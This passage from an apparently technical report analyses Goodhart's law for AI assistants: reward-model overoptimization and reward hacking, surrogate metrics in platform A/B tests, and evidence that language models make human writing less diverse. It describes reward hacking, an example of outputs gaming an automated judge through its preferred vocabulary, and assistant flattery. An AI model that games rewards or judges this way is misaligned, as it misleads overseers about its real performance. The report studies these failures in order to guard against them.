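Suppose the company keeps only versions that score above 0.25. A version with no true effect passes only with an error above 0.25, while one with a true effect of 0.05 passes with an error above 0.20. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.05, an error above 0.20 is about 110 times as common as one above 0.25. True effects near 0.05 are about 23 times rarer than effects near zero when their standard deviation, σ, is 0.02, but among the versions kept, those with the larger effect still outnumber those with no effect by about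 five to one. If instead the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³, an error above 0.20 is only about twice as common as one above 0.25, and the versions with no effect outnumber the better ones by about twelve to one.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result for each case. The results describe what happens to the true goal when a company accepts any candidate who scores above a threshold, and then raises the threshold. Both require the error to be independent of the goal, and the goal to have a finite mean.

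- With heavy-tailed errors, the average goal among accepted candidates returns to the average for unselected ones. The error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The goal must also have a tail lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t, where t is the threshold.
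- With light-tailed errors, the average goal among accepted candidates rises without limit. The chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of one above t, must go to zero as t grows, and the goal must have no upper limit.

Life satisfaction on a ten-point scale and the errors in measuring it both have upper limits, so neither theorem applies literally to the company's survey. But errors can behave as if they were heavy-tailed over the range that matters. A diversity score that rises steeply for gibberish might have errors like this.

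El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, look at the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring candidates. They call Goodhart's law weak if further selection becomes useless and strong if it becomes harmful. With independent errors, their results include the following:

| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Effect of stricter selection |
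|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation falls to zero, but extremely slowly |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The goal improves and then levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to its unselected average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | The correlation becomes negative |

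A high correlation between a measure and its goal in ordinary data does not show how strict selection must be before it does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule from the case where the goal is uniformly distributed and the errors follow a power law. Under this rule, keeping fewer than the top 14 percent of candidates can be counterproductive even when the correlation is 0.99. When the goal also follows a power law, the harm can start much later, and in one of their examples it appears only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million.

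The outcome can be far worse when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet selection drives the goal towards minus infinity. In their example the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors, so the highest scores increasingly come from them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the independence assumption and finds a case where lighter-tailed errors make the goal fall faster. A company therefore has to know how the errors relate to the goal, as well as how large they can get, to judge whether a measure is safe to select on.

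El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change what a user wants. The measure used to choose the system underestimated how strongly the user would be drawn to what they had already seen. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The best candidate had a true value of 56,539, but the one with the highest measured score had a true value of only 986. The simulation is deliberately simple, and they don't offer it as strong evidence about real systems. It shows how a measure can fail because the product changes its users, which an assistant may also do.

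Developers often rely on the KL penalty to keep training within the range where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. A model could behave exactly as before in almost every conversation and very rarely produce a response with an enormous, mistaken reward. Its average reward would be high and its KL divergence close to zero, but the model would not have really improved.

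They then tested whether existing reward models have this weakness. The rewards from one open model, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normally distributed across 16,000 texts written by another language model. They also searched for strings with extreme rewards, but using the best one they found in 1 percent of responses would have produced about 13 nats of KL divergence and barely raised the average reward. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, though the search covered only a tiny share of possible strings.

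### Curves of reward-model overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far optimization can go before it starts to do harm. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized responses against these proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

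The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Here a describes the early gains and b the damage that builds up later. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the peak was higher and came at a larger d. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

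Gao and colleagues also derived the reliability formula, for a normal goal with errors that are either normal or confined to a small range. If regression to the mean were the only problem, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy. They attributed the gold score's fall mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, as training produced responses unlike those in the reward model's own training data. But Kwa and colleagues found that rewards were light-tailed, so selection would stay useful if errors were independent of quality. They think the most likely explanation is that errors aren't independent, and that responses with inflated rewards tend to be bad in other ways. The company in the worked example has the same problem when gaming and true effects are negatively correlated.

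Later researchers have found similar curves with other methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that quality also declines at high KL divergence when developers train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. It describes a rise and then a decline in quality as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among responses. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, is more cautious, citing work by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. An imperfect proxy that overstates every response's quality by the same amount, for instance, doesn't have to cause a decline, because it still ranks the responses correctly.

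The newest of these studies adds the amount of data to the picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory says that the achievable true gain grows roughly as

√(smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, the data cannot support further improvement, and more optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Returns to data diminish quickly. When data are the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40 percent.

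The peak gold score in their experiments fitted this formula well and clearly did not grow in proportion to M or to its square root. For the smallest proxies, though, log M without the square root fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected sampled responses rather than training a new assistant, and their gold standard was again a model. Neither they nor Gao and colleagues could measure the gap between raters' preferences and what is good for people, which may be the largest source of error in a wellbeing measure.

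### Pressure from a gate and from training

OpenAI's post on measuring Goodhart's law also gives a formula for how strongly a release gate selects. A gate that accepts a fraction p of versions causes a KL divergence of −log p, which is 0.7 nats if half pass and 2.3 if a tenth pass. Picking the best of ten versions causes a divergence of log 10 − 9/10, or 1.4 nats, far below the about 10 nats that OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs reached.

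For normally distributed scores, 10 nats can raise the average by at most √20 (about 4.5) standard deviations, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. In the example with independent gaming, the score would rise by up to 0.51 points, of which 0.016 would be true gain. Both are about three times the best-of-ten figures, and true gain is still 3 percent of the total. So if the errors were normal and independent, stronger pressure would produce more improvement and the same proportion of gaming. Training on the measure is riskier than gating on it because training can go far enough for heavy tails, or a link between gaming and harm, to dominate.

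Training gets that far because each step starts from the model the previous step produced. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run that reaches 10 nats after 1,000 steps would therefore pass the 1.4 nats of a best-of-ten choice at around step 370. Repeated selection between versions can add up too. If a company picks the best of ten versions, builds ten more from the winner and repeats, it reaches about 10 nats after seven rounds, assuming the nats add. Trying all 70 versions on a society would take nearly 12 years at six releases a year, but the company could test them in months with a score that takes an afternoon to compute.

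A company can also weaken its own gate by remeasuring versions that fail. Suppose a version must score at least 0.05 to pass, there is no gaming, and τ is 0.05. A version with no true effect passes a single measurement 16 percent of the time. If the company measures it up to five times under independent shocks and stops at the first pass, the version passes 58 percent of the time.

KL divergence is only a rough guide to these risks. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare methods, because reinforcement learning produces more of it than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour. Wahi gives an example that involved no model training. One prompt revision raised the share of outputs whose reasoning passed an automated judge from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at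 its actual task, identifying defects, did not change.

### Fast proxies and late discovery

Fast proxies are attractive because outcome data are scarce. A company that gets six wellbeing results a year would need more than 300 years to collect 2,000, roughly the number of comparisons at which the reward models in the 2022 experiments began to do better than chance. The company could collect millions of thumbs-up ratings, or millions of a model's predictions of wellbeing from conversations, much sooner.

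A model by Aouad and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how little optimization such scarce data can support. Results for ten versions justify at most log 11, or 2.4 nats, of optimization, however precise they are. The model assumes that one version's result gives no information about any other version. A company that can generalize from one version to the next can do better, but only if its generalizations are correct.

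A fast proxy is the better choice under favourable assumptions. Suppose the proxy has the same gaming term as before but no common shocks, and the company uses it to screen 1,000 versions. The table compares this case with the earlier ones.

| Measure used for selection | Versions tested | Average winning score | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow survey, no gaming | 10 | 0.083 | 0.011 |
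| Slow survey, independent gaming | 10 | 0.175 | 0.005 |
| Fast proxy, independent gaming | 1,000 | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Fast proxy, gaming correlated −0.5 with true effect | 1,000 | 0.297 | −0.021 |

With independent gaming, the fast proxy does slightly better than the clean but slow survey, because the company can test many more versions. With a correlation of −0.5, the same procedure makes people worse off. The winning scores are similar in both cases, so the company can't tell from the proxy which case it is in.

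The company would have to check against the outcome itself, and here the scarcity of data causes a second problem. The loss of 0.021 points is about as large as the effect in the previous section's example, so detecting it by comparing releases would take about 29 years. Throughout that time the proxy would look good, and the company would see no reason to stop optimizing it.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which a proxy breaks down, and that strong optimization plausibly leads to harm by default. It concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. The theorems support the claim about locating the breakdown better than the claim about harm, since they also describe cases in which selection keeps helping, and the tests of reward models found no sign of the heavy tails that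 would rule those cases out. But a company would need outcome data to learn which case applies to its own measure. A randomized holdout could supply some of that data much sooner than 29 years, if the harm falls on the users themselves and appears while the holdout lasts.

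## Platform experiments that predict long-run effects from short-run ones

For years, online platforms have made decisions using short-run results as surrogates for long-run effects. A social media company wants to know whether people will still use its product in six months, but its staff have to decide within days or weeks whether to keep a change. They run A/B tests, which are randomized comparisons of the current version with a changed one. Most of these tests last two weeks or less, so they can't measure use at six months.

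Sigerson and colleagues give the fullest account of how well short-run effects predict long-run ones. The standard problem at their workshop of 26 experts was to use seven days of data on clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a change in the ranking of posts would affect the number of daily users six months later. They suggest that predicting the long-run effects of a change to a chatbot's model or system prompt may be a similar problem.

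### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out the standard way to combine several short-run measures into one prediction. The method needs two sets of data. The experiment records which group each person was in and their short-run results, but not the long-run outcome. An older dataset records short-run results and the long-run outcome, but not who received the treatment. From the older data, researchers estimate the surrogate index:

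μ(s, x) = average long-run outcome among people with short-run results s and background x

They then calculate μ for everyone in the experiment. The difference between the two groups' averages is the predicted long-run effect.

One of the paper's examples is class size. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 2 points and reading scores by 1 point. In older records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. Years before the pupils are old enough to graduate, the index predicts that smaller classes will raise the graduation rate by 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3 percentage points.

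The prediction is correct under two assumptions, besides the random assignment that an A/B test provides. The first, surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the outcome only through the short-run measures, so among people with the same s and x, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help predict the outcome. Surrogacy fails if smaller classes also make children more persistent, and persistence helps them graduate without raising their test scores. The second, comparability, is that the relation between short-run results and the outcome is the same in the older data as in the new experiment. Researchers can't test these assumptions from the two datasets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome.

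Athey and colleagues had nine years of results from four sites of a job-training programme in California, so they could check predictions of long-run effects against measured ones. They set aside the long-run results from the Riverside site and predicted them using data from the other three. Using employment records from only the first six quarters, they came close to the nine-year effect on employment, with standard errors 35 percent smaller than those from measuring it directly. All four sites ran the same programme in the same state, which should have made them more comparable. The smaller standard errors also depend on the method's assumptions being true. As participants in the workshop pointed out, an index of short-run outcomes can give a narrow margin of error around a biased estimate.

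### The surrogate paradox

An index can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose half of a video service's users are committed and will stay regardless, while the other half are casual and might leave. A new design leads committed users to watch three more hours a week and casual users to watch one hour less, so average viewing rises by an hour. In the older data, people who watched an hour more were 2 percentage points more likely to stay, because committed users watch more. The index therefore predicts a 2-point gain in retention. But the extra hours make no difference to whether committed users stay, and the lost hour makes casual users 2 points less likely to stay, so overall retention falls by 1 point.

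Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Commitment is a confounder here, a hidden trait that affects both the surrogate and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a confounder can break surrogacy even when the treatment works entirely through the short-run measures. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment on the radio service Pandora, in which several methods based on observational data gave biased estimates of the long-run effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

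### The Netflix tests

The best evidence that surrogates work in practice comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed finished tests of the company's recommendation algorithms, with 1,098 test arms (changed versions) in total. They used the first 14 days of each test to predict the average effect over 63 days. Their surrogate was earlier readings of the outcome itself, known as an autosurrogate. They counted a version as worth launching if its effect was positive and statistically significant.

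The two-week and two-month launch decisions agreed about 95 percent of the time. Of the versions that qualified for launch based on the index, 79 percent also passed at two months, and these made up 65 percent of all versions that passed at two months. These figures imply that only about 10 percent of versions passed at two months. The 95 percent agreement is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because a rule of never launching anything would have agreed about 90 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 versions, about 96 would have passed at two months, and 79 would have qualified based on the index, including 62 of those 96.

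More reassuringly, Netflix would never have launched a version whose measured two-month effect was significantly negative if it had relied on the index. The main drawback was missed improvements, which Zhang and colleagues argue Netflix could make up for by running about 53 percent more tests. Switching from two-month to two-week tests could allow up to four times as many.

Two features of the comparison made the index look more accurate. The 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so the surrogate already covered 22 percent of the outcome period. Both results also came from the same users, so a version that happened to be assigned users who would have scored higher anyway looked good on both.

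Workshop participants mostly agreed that effects rarely reverse sign, and thought the published literature exaggerates how common reversals are because they make interesting stories. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find any experiment in which a significant effect had become significant in the opposite direction. The size of an effect changes more often. At Pinterest, the effect of a badging feature on daily users shrank from 7 percent to 2.5 percent. At Pandora, some effects of advertising were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

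Long experiments are a biased sample. Teams usually stop a test early if a change is obviously bad, so they have less long-run evidence about harmful changes than about helpful ones. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is still scarce.

### Reversals at Facebook and YouTube

Most of the known reversals are in a few areas, of which content quality is the most relevant to AI assistants. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects several examples. The table adds one more from Sigerson and colleagues.

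| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users | After one month, the number of posts they saw was up about 0.4 percent | After two years, their overall activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5 percent | After three months, watch time was above that of a holdout group |
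| Facebook sent people only the notifications it judged relevant | Time spent fell at first | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |

The quality terms with the biggest impact at Facebook were those that pushed down clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show adverts, perhaps because people click on such posts at first but gradually lose interest in a feed full of them. Similarly, when Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into refining their searches, which can look like higher engagement, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

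The evidence for the first two cases is secondhand. The Facebook results come from an internal document and a 2023 book, and the YouTube results come from a 2017 book. Cunningham and colleagues don't give margins of error for either. Still, the cases fit a wider pattern from the earlier workshop, where many participants had found that higher-quality content attracted less engagement but generally believed that many kinds of quality improved long-term retention.

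Flattery from an AI assistant may resemble clickbait in this respect, since it can please someone in every conversation but become tiresome over a year. If so, short tests are least reliable for the changes whose long-run effects matter most. A two-month test like Netflix's might also have missed the reversal in Facebook's two-year experiment.

### Gaming a surrogate

A surrogate that works for one kind of change can fail for another. Athey and colleagues give an example from online advertising. Suppose that in past tests of informative adverts, every 100 extra clicks led to 5 extra purchases. If a clickbait advert then attracted 1,000 extra clicks, the predicted effect would be 50 extra purchases, though the advert might not produce any. Adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the seller's website, would reduce the error because people who feel tricked leave quickly.

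The seven-day notifications described earlier, which a workshop participant called "metric gaming", mislead in the same way. People who came back unprompted after a week had usually found something they liked, but a notification brings people back whether or not they found anything they liked. Surrogacy therefore fails within the new experiment, as does comparability with the older ones.

For this reason, most participants thought that a surrogate index works well only within one class of experiments. An index learned from tests of notifications could mislead a team working on ranking, and it could become outdated as notifications change. At least one participant disagreed and thought that a broadly defined measure could work across classes. The two views are compatible if an index's reliability depends on whether the new change works through the same mechanisms as the old ones.

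Zhang and colleagues applied their index to finished tests, so the 95 percent agreement doesn't show how well the index would predict once teams designed changes to raise it. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix has since assessed a new proxy metric on 123 past tests, adopted it for decisions, and computed it for 257 tests. That makes the metric a release gate in the sense used here, and it could become less reliable if teams learn which changes pass.

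### Learning a surrogate from past experiments

Because observational data are prone to confounding, participants preferred to learn surrogates from experiments when they could. A company takes past experiments in which it measured both short-run and long-run effects, and finds the weights that best predict the long-run effects from the short-run ones. Each experiment counts as one data point, even if it has ten million users.

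A surrogate index learned only this way therefore needs at least as many long-run experiments as it has components. Suppose an index combines activity and satisfaction, and the company has run one long experiment, in which activity rose by 2, satisfaction by 1 and the outcome by 3. Weights of 1 and 1 fit this result perfectly, but so do 1.5 and 0, or 0 and 3. Without noise, a second experiment with a different mix of effects would determine the weights. With noise, the company needs many more experiments. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, used 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict effects on day 55 from the first 20 days. They left out some of the daily readings to reduce the variance of their estimates.

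Even a large archive of experiments can mislead because of correlated measurement error. The company measures short-run and long-run effects on the same users, so if the treated group happens to contain more enthusiastic people, both effects will look larger than they are. Across many experiments, the two estimates will then be correlated even if none of the tested changes had any effect. Researchers can show this by randomly reshuffling which users count as treated, which creates placebo experiments with no true effects but in which the estimates are still correlated.

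The size of the bias follows from the formula for a regression slope:

observed slope = (C + c)/(V + v)

Here C is the covariance between true short-run and long-run effects across experiments, and V is the variance of the true short-run effects. Lowercase c and v are the same quantities for the sampling errors. If no change has any effect, C and V are zero and the slope is c/v, which under ordinary random assignment is the slope across individual users. An archive of weak experiments therefore reproduces the confounded relationship the company was trying to avoid.

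Suppose raising engagement has no effect on people's wellbeing, so C is zero, but people with higher wellbeing also tend to use the assistant more, with a slope of 0.5. If V and v are equal, the company will find a slope of 0.25 and conclude that engagement improves wellbeing. With four times as many users in each experiment, v falls to a quarter of V and the false slope falls to 0.10.

Larger experiments reduce the bias, and so does splitting each experiment's users at random and measuring the short-run effect on one half and the long-run effect on the other. Companies can also estimate the shared error and subtract it, but this can make it harder to choose between proxies. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the fashion retailer Zalando. The shared error was generally larger for the better proxies, so it helped to rank them.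 In a simulation based on these experiments, the uncorrected method put two proxies in the right order 82 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the most aggressive correction.

Provenzano's archive also shows that a long list of experiments may contain little information. A few experiments had so much influence that, for a typical proxy, the 262 provided only about as much information as ten. Only about 10 percent of the variation in measured effects on the company's main outcome came from real differences between the changes tested, a slightly smaller share than in this report's example of selecting versions by wellbeing. When Provenzano used the same customers to make decisions and to evaluate those decisions, shared error more than doubled the apparent benefit of the uncorrected method.

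### Wellbeing as the long-run outcome

An AI company could use these methods to study its own users' wellbeing. It would randomize individual users, survey them after a year in some of its experiments, and learn which short-run measures predicted the survey results. This plan is sound in principle for studying effects on the users themselves, but wellbeing is much harder to study than viewing time.

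On platforms, it is often hard to find a better predictor of a long-run effect than an autosurrogate. For wellbeing, an autosurrogate would be the effect on life satisfaction after two weeks. If an effect of 0.02 points on a ten-point scale takes six months to reach half its full size, as in the earlier example, only about 5 percent of it appears in the first two weeks. Detecting that would take nearly 60 million survey respondents in each group. The company would have to rely on other measures, such as the content of conversations, and assume that surrogacy holds for them.

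Social media companies' experience suggests that small effects are normal. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing and political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare a set of ranking changes with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general wellbeing. If half were in each group, the survey could reliably detect effects as small as about 0.018 standard deviations, or 0.035 points on the ten-point scale used here. It would probably have missed an effect of 0.02 points.

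Narrow outcomes are easier to change than general wellbeing. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 percent but didn't change general wellbeing. One platform at the earlier workshop said it could reduce strangers' unwanted contact with teenagers but found it hard to improve their general wellbeing. An AI company might do better with a specific outcome, such as whether people see their friends less often, than with one number for how their lives are going.

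### From individual users to a whole society

Platform experiments are less useful for measuring society-wide effects. Sigerson and colleagues explicitly leave out methods for estimating the combined effect of many changes. If a company makes 40 changes that each lower its users' wellbeing by 0.005 points, no ordinary A/B test would detect any of them, but the total loss is 0.2 points if the effects add up. A holdout group that receives none of the changes could reveal at least the part of the loss that falls on the users themselves.

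A surrogate for society-wide effects also has to account for people's effects on each other. If my colleague's assistant changes how she writes to me, the effect on my wellbeing doesn't pass through anything the company measures in my conversations, so no set of short-run measures taken from me can satisfy surrogacy for that effect. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem on social media, where many publishers say they respond to changes in ranking. If a publisher rewrites its headlines to suit a new algorithm, people in the control group see the new headlines too.

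The surrogate index predicts an outcome for each unit. When the units are individuals, it can't predict diversity of expression, which is a property of a group. A company could instead randomize regions and use the variety of writing in each one as the outcome. But each trial, however many regions it covers, provides only one data point for learning a surrogate from experiments. An index with five components would need at least five trials, and more to check whether it worked. If each trial took a year, five trials would take five years, unless the company ran several at once in the same regions and their effects simply added together.

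Platforms can also correct for a poor proxy by measuring the outcome itself, which is much harder for a whole society. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, calculates how much weight a company should give the proxy and the outcome when an experiment measures both. ("North star" is the industry's term for the outcome a company cares about.) Larger experiments measure the outcome more precisely, so it should count for more. With the values from Chou's main simulation and both effects in units of their true standard deviations, the formula gives the proxy 99 percent of the weight at 1,000 users per group, 56 percent at 20,000 and 2 percent at a million.

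Surveying more users doesn't remove the common shocks to a society-wide outcome. If those shocks held the outcome's reliability at 0.14, as in the earlier example, and the proxy had no error, the same formula would still give the proxy about 98 percent of the weight, however many people the company surveyed. The calculation also assumes that the true effects on the proxy and the outcome have a correlation of 0.8. A company would need many society-wide experiments to check this.

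## Observed changes in the diversity of what people write

Diversity of expression is easier to observe than wellbeing, because people leave a record of what they write. Researchers have studied the influence of language models on this diversity in two ways. Some ask one group of people to write with a model and another to write without it. Others collect texts by thousands or millions of people from before and after models became common. In the experiments, texts written with a model are mostly more alike than those written without one. The studies of collected texts have conflicting results, partly because they measure diversity in different ways.

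### Experiments with small groups of writers

In the best-known experiment (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), some people wrote short stories on their own and others could first see story ideas from a language model. The ideas made individual stories better but also more similar to each other, according to a summary in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026). Liu and Shu, who reanalysed the 293 stories in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), give the published increase in similarity as 0.56 standard deviations for writers who saw one idea. Padmakumar and He found a similar loss of diversity when people wrote argumentative essays with a model. In a brainstorming experiment that Inoshita and colleagues describe, people who used ChatGPT came up with more ideas each, but the group's ideas were more alike, because the model proposed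 similar ideas to different people.

In a newer experiment, reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They told a control group of 45 to write without a model and let the other 55 use one however they liked. Of those 55, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves and 27 relied heavily on the model. The heavy users' essays were 69 percent more likely than the control group's to stay neutral. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied as the control group. On a map of the essays' meaning, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster away from the rest, while the light users' essays were spread out like the control group's.

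The experiment randomized access to the model but not how much people relied on it. People without a strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but it would average heavy and light use together.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 essays on self-driving cars, which students had written in 2021 and then revised themselves after feedback from an expert. The students made small changes in many different directions, while the models made larger changes in much the same direction, even when told only to correct the grammar. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, whereas the students changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than about 5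 percent.

When a model shifts essays in a shared direction, their diversity falls only if they end up closer together. If it moved every essay by the same amount, they would differ from each other just as much as before. Abdulhai and colleagues say the essays did end up closer together, but support this mainly with plots. Inoshita and colleagues measured a sharp fall in the variance of cohesion, which is more direct evidence of lost variety, though only on that dimension.

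### When only some people use a model

An effect found in experiments may look quite different in a population where only some people use a model. Suppose that unaided texts have a variance of 1 around their average, that texts written with a model have a variance of 0.5 around theirs, and that the two averages are a distance of 1 apart. If a share p of people use the model, the variance of all the texts together is

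(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.5 + p(1 − p) × 1²

The last term accounts for the new cluster formed by the model's texts, which adds variety as long as some people still write without the model. When a quarter of people use the model, the total variance is 1.06, slightly higher than before. At half it is back to 1, and when everybody uses the model it is 0.5. A researcher who measured diversity early on could conclude that models make writing more varied, even though the variance would eventually fall by half.

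Some kinds of writing may be at this early stage. Kosch and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 22 percent of computer science papers showed signs of a model's involvement by late 2024. A commercial detector classified 21 percent of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as generated by a model. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 of these reviews, from papers that had one human and one generated review. The generated reviews were 136 percent more likely to comment on reproducibility, while the human ones were 58 percent more likely to list clarity as a weakness. The generated reviews also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. (The paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point, which doesn't match these averages.) An editor who reads one review of each kind may see a wider range of criticism than before, but if every reviewer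 used a model, comments on clarity would become rarer.

*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looks for traces of authors' native languages in English research abstracts and finds weaker traces in abstracts written since language models became common than in earlier ones. When one model rewrote all the abstracts, the traces weakened by more than the difference between the two periods. Many researchers don't use a model, and those who do probably don't have it rewrite whole abstracts, so the rewriting result is an upper bound on the effect of current use.

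In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that the loss of diversity is already visible in whole populations. Their review cites evidence that stylistic variety is falling on Reddit and in scientific writing. But writing can change for many reasons, so a fall in variety since ChatGPT's release doesn't show that language models caused it.

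### Conversations with ChatGPT before and after new versions

Researchers can look for a cause by checking whether diversity changes when people get a new model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models learn ideas from people, repeat them to other people, and learn them again from what those people write. The paper explores this feedback loop in a mathematical model and a simulation, then tests it on real conversations. If the hypothesis is right, diversity should fall faster each time a version trained on newer human data replaces the last one.

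Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT over 12 months through a separate website. Four months of GPT-4 conversations were missing. They set aside 97,809 conversations that began with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others, mostly from people using the site to run their own software. They then had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change", and arranged about 5.4 million of these concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and related ones on the same branches. The main analysis used only what people wrote, and only the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

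To score diversity, they picked pairs of concepts and measured how large a branch was needed to contain both. Their measure, lineage diversity, can be written as

D = 1 − log(average of T/T(u, v)) / log T

Here T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and T(u, v) is the number in the smallest branch that contains both u and v. Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both, the average ratio is 1 and D is 1. If the smallest branch containing each pair has 1,000 concepts, the average ratio is 1,000 and D is 0.5. If everybody mentions the same concept, D is 0.

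Because the formula averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, a few close pairs can dominate the score. Suppose that in the same tree, one pair in a thousand is the same concept twice and the others are completely unrelated. The average ratio is then about 1,001, so D is 0.5, the same as when every pair meets in a branch of 1,000. An election that many people ask about could therefore lower the score sharply, even if their opinions about it were as varied as before.

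Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. When Qiu and colleagues included all concepts and all conversations, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that people may have moved some tasks from one model to the other, but they don't think this explains why the trends in value-laden concepts differed between the models.

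They then looked at the dates on which the website switched to a new version. Three switches had usable data, two for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4. A regression kink design fits one curve to the data before a switch and another to the data after it, and tests whether the slope changes abruptly where they meet. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the date of a switch is evidence that the switch affected the trend. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches (p < 0.05 for each). Other measures mostly agreed, but the result for the second GPT-3.5 switch was ambiguous. At that switch, the trend bent upwards on topic entropy, which treats topics as separate categories however closely related they are (p = 0.06).

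The bends could have appeared because different people started using the site. To check this, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 percent of users and estimated how each person's diversity changed with the number of switches so far, after adjusting for time, language and other characteristics. All six estimates were negative. Two were significant, topic entropy (p = 0.035) and the average difference in topics between pairs of conversations (p = 0.030). The main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The six estimates come from largely the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be. None of them would be significant after a standard correction for six tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.008.

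Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They warn that kink designs can fail to separate the effect of a switch from other changes over time. They also say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. They recommend randomized experiments and think that companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run them.

### What three switches can show

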